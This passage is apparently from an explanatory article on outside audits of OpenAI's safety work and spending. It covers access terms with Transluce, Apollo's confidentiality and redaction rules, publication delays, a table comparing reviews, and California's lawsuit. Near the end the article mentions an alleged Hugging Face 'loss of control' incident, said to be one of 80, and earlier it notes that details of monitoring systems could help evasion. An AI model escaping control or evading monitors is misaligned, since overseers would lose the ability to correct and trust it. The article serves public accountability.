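Two other terms are worth copying. Transluce will report which access it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will know if OpenAI withheld access to something important. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two organizations hope to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, and a harsh report could put that assessment at risk.

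Goodfire's project is harder to call an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, and OpenAI might then reasonably count its costs as safety spending.

### Confidentiality

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would create security risks, expose intellectual property or be technically infeasible. The first two are serious concerns because a detailed account of how a monitoring system works could help someone evade it, and competitors would want to know how OpenAI trains its models.

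Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. In a related argument in October, METR wrote that experiments on unreleased models would ideally come with access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

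The argument for secrecy applies more to the auditor's evidence about spending than to the result. A list of every research project and the chips each one uses would show competitors which ideas a company thinks are promising. A figure of 7.7% for all dedicated safety work would reveal very little about those ideas. OpenAI has already published some figures on its chip allocation, so it can't regard all such data as too sensitive to release.

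OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact parts of its reports, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise for technical work, but a company could make a spending report useless by redacting the total budget. A contract for a spending audit should therefore list what the company can't redact, such as the share spent on safety, the total used to calculate it, the definition of safety and any uncorrected errors.

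Companies may also want a delay before publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense if an assessor has found a security hole, because publishing the details could help attackers. But a company can't change what it spent last year, so for a spending audit it would need only enough time to correct factual errors in the draft.

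### Would any of this reveal safety spending?

| Rule or review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the public gets | Would it reveal safety spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | Nothing guaranteed | Only if a shortage breaks a control |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, but with rules against shopping | A full, summarised or redacted report | Possibly, if the company publishes a spending claim |
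| Future of Life Institute's index | The institute reviews companies itself | The index | Only what companies disclose |
| Review of the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI controlled access to its site | Published findings | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Reports, with possible redactions | No |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, might reveal more than any of these reviews. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. To support the accusation about growth, the state's lawyers could ask for internal budget requests and the executives' replies. Documents of that kind persuaded the judge in the San Bruno case. But Bonta's claims are still allegations, and a settlement could keep the documents private.
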